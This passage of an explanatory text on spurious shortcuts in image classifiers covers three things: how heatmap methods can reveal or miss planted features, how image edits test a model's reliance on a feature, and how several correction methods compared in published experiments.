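These results are more encouraging than those for images, since someone who reads the top two words doesn't need to know in advance which words to look for. But an invented word is easy to notice in a film review, and a real shortcut might be an ordinary word. In one of Bastings and colleagues' examples, BERT classified a sentence containing the name "Eastwood". Gradient length ranked the name highest, integrated gradients put it in the middle, and LIME and gradient times input ranked it lowest. A developer who saw only one of these explanations could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether the network relied on the name.

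### When the planted patch is absent

Bastings and colleagues explained only texts that contained the shortcut. A developer working with images may have only ones without it, and two recent experiments with planted patches gave conflicting results about what heatmaps show for such images.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows, using sheep photographs with a red square in the bottom right corner. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. A user might have concluded that the network had looked at the right object and misjudged it, when the cause was the missing square.

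Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes written with AI assistance, got a different result on small photographs of cats and cars. One network learnt from ordinary photographs, and another from photographs in which every car had a white square in the top left corner. The second network was 98.0% accurate when the test cars had the square but only 63.0% accurate when they did not. Birchfield counted how often the highest point of a heatmap was inside the square or the place where it would have been:

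| Network | Test photographs | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without squares | with squares | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with squares | with squares | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with squares | without squares | 56% | 92% |

Grad-CAM usually highlighted the corner where the square normally appeared, even in photographs without the square. This would be a useful warning to someone who had never heard of the square, because there is no obvious reason for heatmaps to repeatedly highlight an empty corner.

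Several differences could explain why Bacha and George saw nothing similar. They show a single photograph, and their network had already learnt to recognise objects from ImageNet, so it may have responded more strongly to the sheep. Birchfield trained a very small network and always put the square in the same place. If its position had varied, the heatmaps would have had no usual place to highlight. Birchfield also gives no figures for the ordinary network on photographs without squares, the natural baseline.

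Bacha and George's own method avoids the problem by explaining the training data. For a given test image, it finds the training images that would change the network's weights in the most similar way. The similarity of a training image to a test image is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

S = cos(∇L_test, ∇L_train)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the network's error on an image with respect to its weights. The method then computes how S would change with each pixel of the training image and draws the result as a heatmap over that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with red squares, and the heatmaps highlighted the squares. As Bacha and George increased the share of sheep photographs with a square, the method assigned more importance to the squares and the network recognised fewer sheep without them.

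To check the method on a separate collection of photographs, the researchers kept only the most important 10% of a training image's pixels and trained the network for one more step on the result. This reduced the error on the test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%. The heatmaps therefore identify pixels that influence what the network learns.

The comparison with Grad-CAM is not quite fair, because Grad-CAM explained an image without a square and the new method explained images with one. Running LRP or LIME on a sample of training images would be a simpler way to include features missing from the test images. People discovered the source tags in PASCAL VOC from ordinary heatmaps because the tags were in photographs they happened to explain.

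## Confirming that the model relies on a feature and correcting it

A suspicious heatmap may lead a developer to hypothesize that a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a horse classifier relying on source tags. The developer can test this directly by editing the feature in images, because the result depends on the model's output and not on an explanation method. If the model does rely on the feature, the developer can correct the model in one of several ways, then repeat the edits to check whether the correction worked.

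### Testing the hypothesis

The test has four parts:

1. Remove the feature from images that contain it, and record how far the score of the suspected class falls relative to the other classes.
2. Add the feature to images of other classes that lack it, and record how far the same difference rises.
3. Repeat both with a control edit of the same size, such as covering a patch of grass as large as the tag or pasting in a strip of unrelated text.
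4. Divide the test images into groups by label and feature, and measure accuracy in each. If no real car photograph has a source tag, paste tags onto some.

The two invented networks give clearly different results:

| Test | Object-and-tag model | Object-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tag from a horse photograph | horse score falls from 5 to 3 | stays at 3 |
| Add a tag to a car photograph | rises from 0 to 3, prediction becomes "horse" | stays at 0 |
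| Accuracy on horses with and without tags | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Accuracy on cars with and without tags | 0% and 100% | 100% and 100% |

The test confirms that the model relies on the feature if removing it lowers the score and adding it raises the score, both by clearly more than the control edits do. Low accuracy in the groups where the feature and label don't match shows that this reliance also causes mistakes. If the score moves but the predicted class never changes, the model relies on the feature only partly, and the spurious score would not detect this partial reliance. Group accuracies alone are weaker evidence than edits, because the groups may differ in ways other than the feature.

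The test shows no sign that the model relies on the feature if neither edit has more effect than its control and accuracy is about the same in all the groups. This result applies only to the feature as tested, because a model that doesn't respond to one website's tag might still respond to another's.

Removing only part of a feature can also lead to the wrong conclusion that a model doesn't rely on it. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) trained networks on bird photographs in which the background almost always matched the type of bird. In one network, accuracy differed by 24.2 percentage points between the best and worst groups, compared with about 3 points for a network trained on balanced data. They then covered 32 of the 256 squares in each image, choosing ones that their method linked to the background shortcut.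 Accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, and the gap between groups grew slightly. Most of the background was still visible, which is probably why the network still relied on it.

Covering random squares instead lowered accuracy by 8.7 points. Some of those squares may have contained parts of the bird, and the masked images also looked unlike the training data. A good control should cover neither the object nor the suspected feature.

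### Penalising relevance in forbidden regions

One correction trains the network to produce heatmaps with little relevance outside the object. The ISNet architecture does this with LRP:

1. Mark the object in every training image, by hand or with a segmentation model.
2. Run the network and compute an LRP heatmap for every class.
3. Measure the relevance in the background, counting negative relevance as well as positive.
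4. Adjust the weights to reduce both this background relevance and the classification error.

The combined loss is:

L = (1 − P) · L_class + P · L_heatmap

P is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the network needs neither the marked objects nor the heatmaps, so it runs as fast as an ordinary classifier. The method can't correct a shortcut inside the object, such as a person's sex in a photograph of a face.

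Step 2 covers every class because a heatmap for the predicted class alone can miss the shortcut. Suppose the horse score is 3o and the car score is 2.5 − 3t. Adding a source tag to a photograph without a horse lowers the car score from 2.5 to −0.5, so the model predicts "horse" with a score of 0. The tag has no relevance in the heatmap for "horse" because it affects only the car score.

Computing a heatmap for every class makes training slow when there are many classes. In *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) considered combining all the classes in one heatmap, but opposite contributions can cancel. If a tag adds 2 to the horse score and subtracts 2 from the car score, its combined relevance is 0 even though it changes the difference between the scores by 4. Their solutions include adding a second combined heatmap computed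 with the positive-only rule, in which nothing cancels, and explaining the log odds of the least likely class, ln(P/(1 − P)), which depend on all the scores. With two classes, these log odds are the difference between the two scores.

### A clean heatmap from an unchanged shortcut

Even with a heatmap for every class, training may find a way to lower the relevance while keeping the shortcut. Suppose a network computes part of its horse score from two hidden units:

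6 · ReLU(t) − 6 · ReLU(t − 0.5)

The score is 3 with a tag and 0 without one, so the tag alone can trigger "horse". When the tag is present (t = 1), the basic LRP rule gives it a relevance of 6 through one unit and −6 through the other. These sum to 0, and the bias of −0.5 absorbs the remaining 3. The heatmap is therefore blank where the tag is, even though removing the tag lowers the score by 3. The z^B rule, which ISNet uses in the input layer, would give the tag a relevance of 3. But if the same two units were one layer further up, behind a unit that copied t, the tag would get 0 again.

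This example shows what is possible but may not be typical. ISNet's results suggest that the penalty can change which features a network uses. According to Bassi and colleagues, the original ISNet resisted artificial background features and outperformed several other networks on X-rays from sources not used in training. The faster versions also did better than several competing networks at detecting COVID-19 in X-rays from other hospitals. If the penalty had changed only the heatmaps, it would not have improved predictions on images from new hospitals.

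In the brain-tumour study, by contrast, extra training moved heatmaps onto the tumour without consistently improving faithfulness. This doesn't contradict ISNet's results, because the training rewarded consistent heatmaps and did not penalise background relevance. But it shows that a better-placed heatmap is not enough to confirm a correction. After training, a developer should repeat the image edits and measure the group accuracies again.

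### Removing a direction from the activations

A feature such as a watermark often changes a layer's values in a consistent direction. Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) finds that direction and removes it:

1. Take images of one class, some with the feature and some without, so that the direction does not also capture the difference between classes.
2. Record the values in a chosen layer, and subtract the average without the feature from the average with it. This gives the direction. (An alternative is to use the weights of a linear classifier that separates the two sets.)
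3. Insert a step after that layer that sets every image's position along the direction to the average for images without the feature.
4. If necessary, retrain the layers after this step while keeping the earlier ones fixed.

If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, a holds an image's values and z holds the average values without the feature, step 3 computes:

a′ = a − v(vᵀa) + v(vᵀz)

Suppose a layer has two units, with average values of (3, 2.2) for horses with tags and (3, 0.2) for horses without them. The direction is (0, 1), so the correction changes an image's values from (3.4, 2.5) to (3.4, 0.2). This removes the tag's effect without changing the first unit.

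Real features are not always this easy to separate. If the direction were (0.6, 0.8), the same correction would also lower the first unit's value from 3.4 to about 2.2, and that unit might represent the horse's shape. P-ClArC also applies the correction to every image, including those without the feature.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) uses the same direction, v, but retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to changes along v. The penalty is usually the square of the dot product between v and the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's values. Like the heatmap penalty, this targets the gradient, so the network could in principle still rely on the feature to some extent.

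### Retraining on counterfactual images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds images that contradict the shortcut:

1. Train a generative model on the available images.
2. For each image, use it to find a small, realistic change that alters the classifier's prediction.
3. Ask a teacher, normally a human expert, whether the true class has changed too.
4. If it has not, keep the original label and add the altered image to the training data.
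5. Retrain the classifier.

In an example from Delzer and Bender, a classifier distinguishes smiling from unsmiling faces, and every photograph has a watermark that is usually bolder on the smiling ones. In one case, the generated change only made the watermark bolder, and the prediction changed to "smiling". This is direct evidence that the classifier relied on the watermark. Adding the altered image to the training data with the label "not smiling" gives the classifier an example of a bold watermark on an unsmiling face.

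CFKD doesn't need labels that record which images contain the feature, and it can work even if the training data contain no counterexamples. But it depends on realistic alterations and a teacher who is not misled by the same feature.

### Reweighting or balancing groups

Other methods require a group label for each image but don't use explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using a set with equal numbers of images from every group. It assumes that the network has already learnt the right features but gives them too little weight.

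Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains on all the images but gives more weight to groups with a higher loss. It can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, where C is a constant set by the user. This adds 0.35C for a group of 8 images and 0.05C for a group of 392. Small groups are easy to memorise, so Group DRO also needs strong regularisation, which discourages large model weights.

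### Cleaning the training data

*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau et al., 2026) removes the spurious feature from the training images instead. Its method, DictXAI, learns a dictionary of small patterns, such as pen strokes, and describes each image as a weighted sum of a few of them. LRP or another method then gives every pattern a relevance score. Deleting the patterns that make up a watermark removes it from the images, and any number of new networks can then train on the cleaned data.

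In one test, researchers added a stripe, a dotted line or a signature to every handwritten 6 in a training set. They then removed patterns to clean the data, trained new networks on it, and tested them on digits in which the mark was equally common in every class. With the best removal level, which was 1.0% to 5.8% of the patterns, accuracy was 0.7, 0.0 and 0.2 percentage points below that of networks trained on unmarked digits. When they used LRP to remove individual pixels instead, the best results required removing 5.7% to 9.6% of the pixels, and heatmaps of the retrained networks still showed some reliance on the mark.

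The researchers chose the patterns by their overlap with the mark's known location, so the experiment tests removing a known feature rather than discovering one. They also used test data to find the best removal level, and a developer might not have that data.

### A comparison of five corrections

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD on small datasets with severe spurious correlations. They used five sources of images:

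| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | dark or bright square | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | smiling or not | opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | blond or not | sex |
| Camelyon17 | breast cancer in tissue or not | hospital, visible in the colour of the image |
| Follicles | early or growing ovarian follicle | size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each dataset except Follicles, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the feature agreed with the label in 98% of each class, which left two rare groups. In the asymmetric version, the feature was evenly split in one class and almost constant in the other, which left one rare group. Each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles had 1,507 images and a correlation they had not created.

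They trained one ResNet-18 on each dataset and applied every correction to the same network. On the symmetric smiling data, the uncorrected network had a validation accuracy of 94.0%, but its accuracy fell to 51.3% when all four groups were equally common. The main measure was therefore the average of the accuracies in the four groups. With correct group labels, the results in percent were:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
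|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
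| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD was the most consistent method, with the best result on six of the nine datasets and the second-best on two. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it left the average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because judging altered tissue images takes expert knowledge. P-ClArC and Group DRO were the only methods that improved the average on every dataset.

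Some of the conditions favoured CFKD. Bender had helped to develop it, and in place of a human teacher it used a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. DFR normally uses images held back from the original training, but here it reused training images, in most cases only 32. The uncorrected networks usually classified all 32 correctly, which left DFR almost no errors to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images, it came second. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was used to repair a finished one. With only one network per dataset, small differences between methods may also be due to chance.

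### Missing group labels and tiny validation sets

All the methods except CFKD needed group labels, which developers rarely have. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps. This worked well for the background brightness in Squares, but it produced only partial labels for symmetric Camelyon17 and no usable ones for either version of the blond data or for the asymmetric smiling data. On the symmetric smiling data, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one rare group, but only 6 of them had the right watermark.

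Sex is a complex feature that affects many parts of a face, and a handful of rare images may be too varied to form a group. SpRAy also found other patterns, grouping some tissue images by a black bar and some faces by background colour. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew most of the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots.

SpRAy's labels usually made the corrections less effective. On Follicles, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%. On symmetric Squares, it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. RR-ClArC's results therefore also vary for other reasons.

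One of those reasons is the validation data. Developers try many settings and keep the one with the best average group accuracy. With two validation images in a rare group, each image changes that average by 12.5 percentage points. A network that is right about half the time in that group will classify both images correctly in a quarter of cases. Among hundreds of settings, one can easily get the best average by luck. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric blond data, applying the correction after layer 1 scored best on the validation images, although layer 6 was best on the test data.

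The problem was worst for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have many settings. CFKD avoided it by deciding when to stop training based on how often the teacher agreed that an altered image's class had changed.

### Where in a network shortcuts lie

P-ClArC requires choosing a layer to correct, while DFR retrains only the last layer, on the assumption that this is enough. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) investigated how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They divided four types of image network into six blocks and trained pairs of networks side by side, with some blocks shared between the two. The remaining blocks were trained on clean images in one network and on images with a spurious correlation in the other. They then compared the two networks' errors on clean test images to see what difference the unshared blocks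 made.

No single block accounted for the whole effect. Early and middle blocks mostly learnt to represent the spurious feature, while later blocks mostly stopped using the features that would have worked on clean images. Where the effect arose also depended on the data. Networks usually represented a digit pasted into the corner of a photograph earlier than the correlation between sex and hair colour, and about 60% of the latter arose in the block just before the last layer.

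Tsoy and Konstantinov's results offer some support for DFR. When the last layer was trained on clean data and every other block on the spurious data, only 12% to 33% of the additional error remained. But the last layer had a full set of clean training images, not 32. The type of network and the dataset explained most of the variation in where spurious features were represented, so they recommend choosing layers separately for each combination of network and dataset.

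### Correcting a network while it runs

Achara and colleagues also tried to reduce shortcuts without retraining the network. Like OSCAR, their method compares the network's heatmaps with those of an attribute network and a baseline trained on balanced data, but it does so for each image. It then groups images with similar patterns, because a shortcut may appear in different places in different images. In each region, it multiplies the network's internal values by:

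γ = (1 − s)(1 + k)

Here, s measures how strongly the region is linked to the shortcut, and k measures how strongly it is linked to the task. Both range from 0 to 1. A region linked only to the shortcut is switched off, and one linked only to the task counts double.

They tested two types of network on five datasets of faces, birds, chest X-rays, tissue and skin. The gap between the best and worst groups narrowed in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 percentage points, and overall accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.7 points. As a control, they shuffled the shortcut scores between regions, and the change in the gap ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 7.1-point increase. The control did not strengthen any task regions, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from choosing the right regions. Weakening only the shortcut regions did not reliably help with tissue and skin images, where differences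 in staining, colour or resolution can affect the whole image.

Repeating the correction five times on a chest X-ray network narrowed the gap from 36.9 to 16.6 points, with almost no change in accuracy. But the method requires a baseline network, which already had a gap of only about 10 points. The baseline also had a smaller gap than the corrected network in all the other cases, so a developer who has a baseline would usually do better to use it instead.
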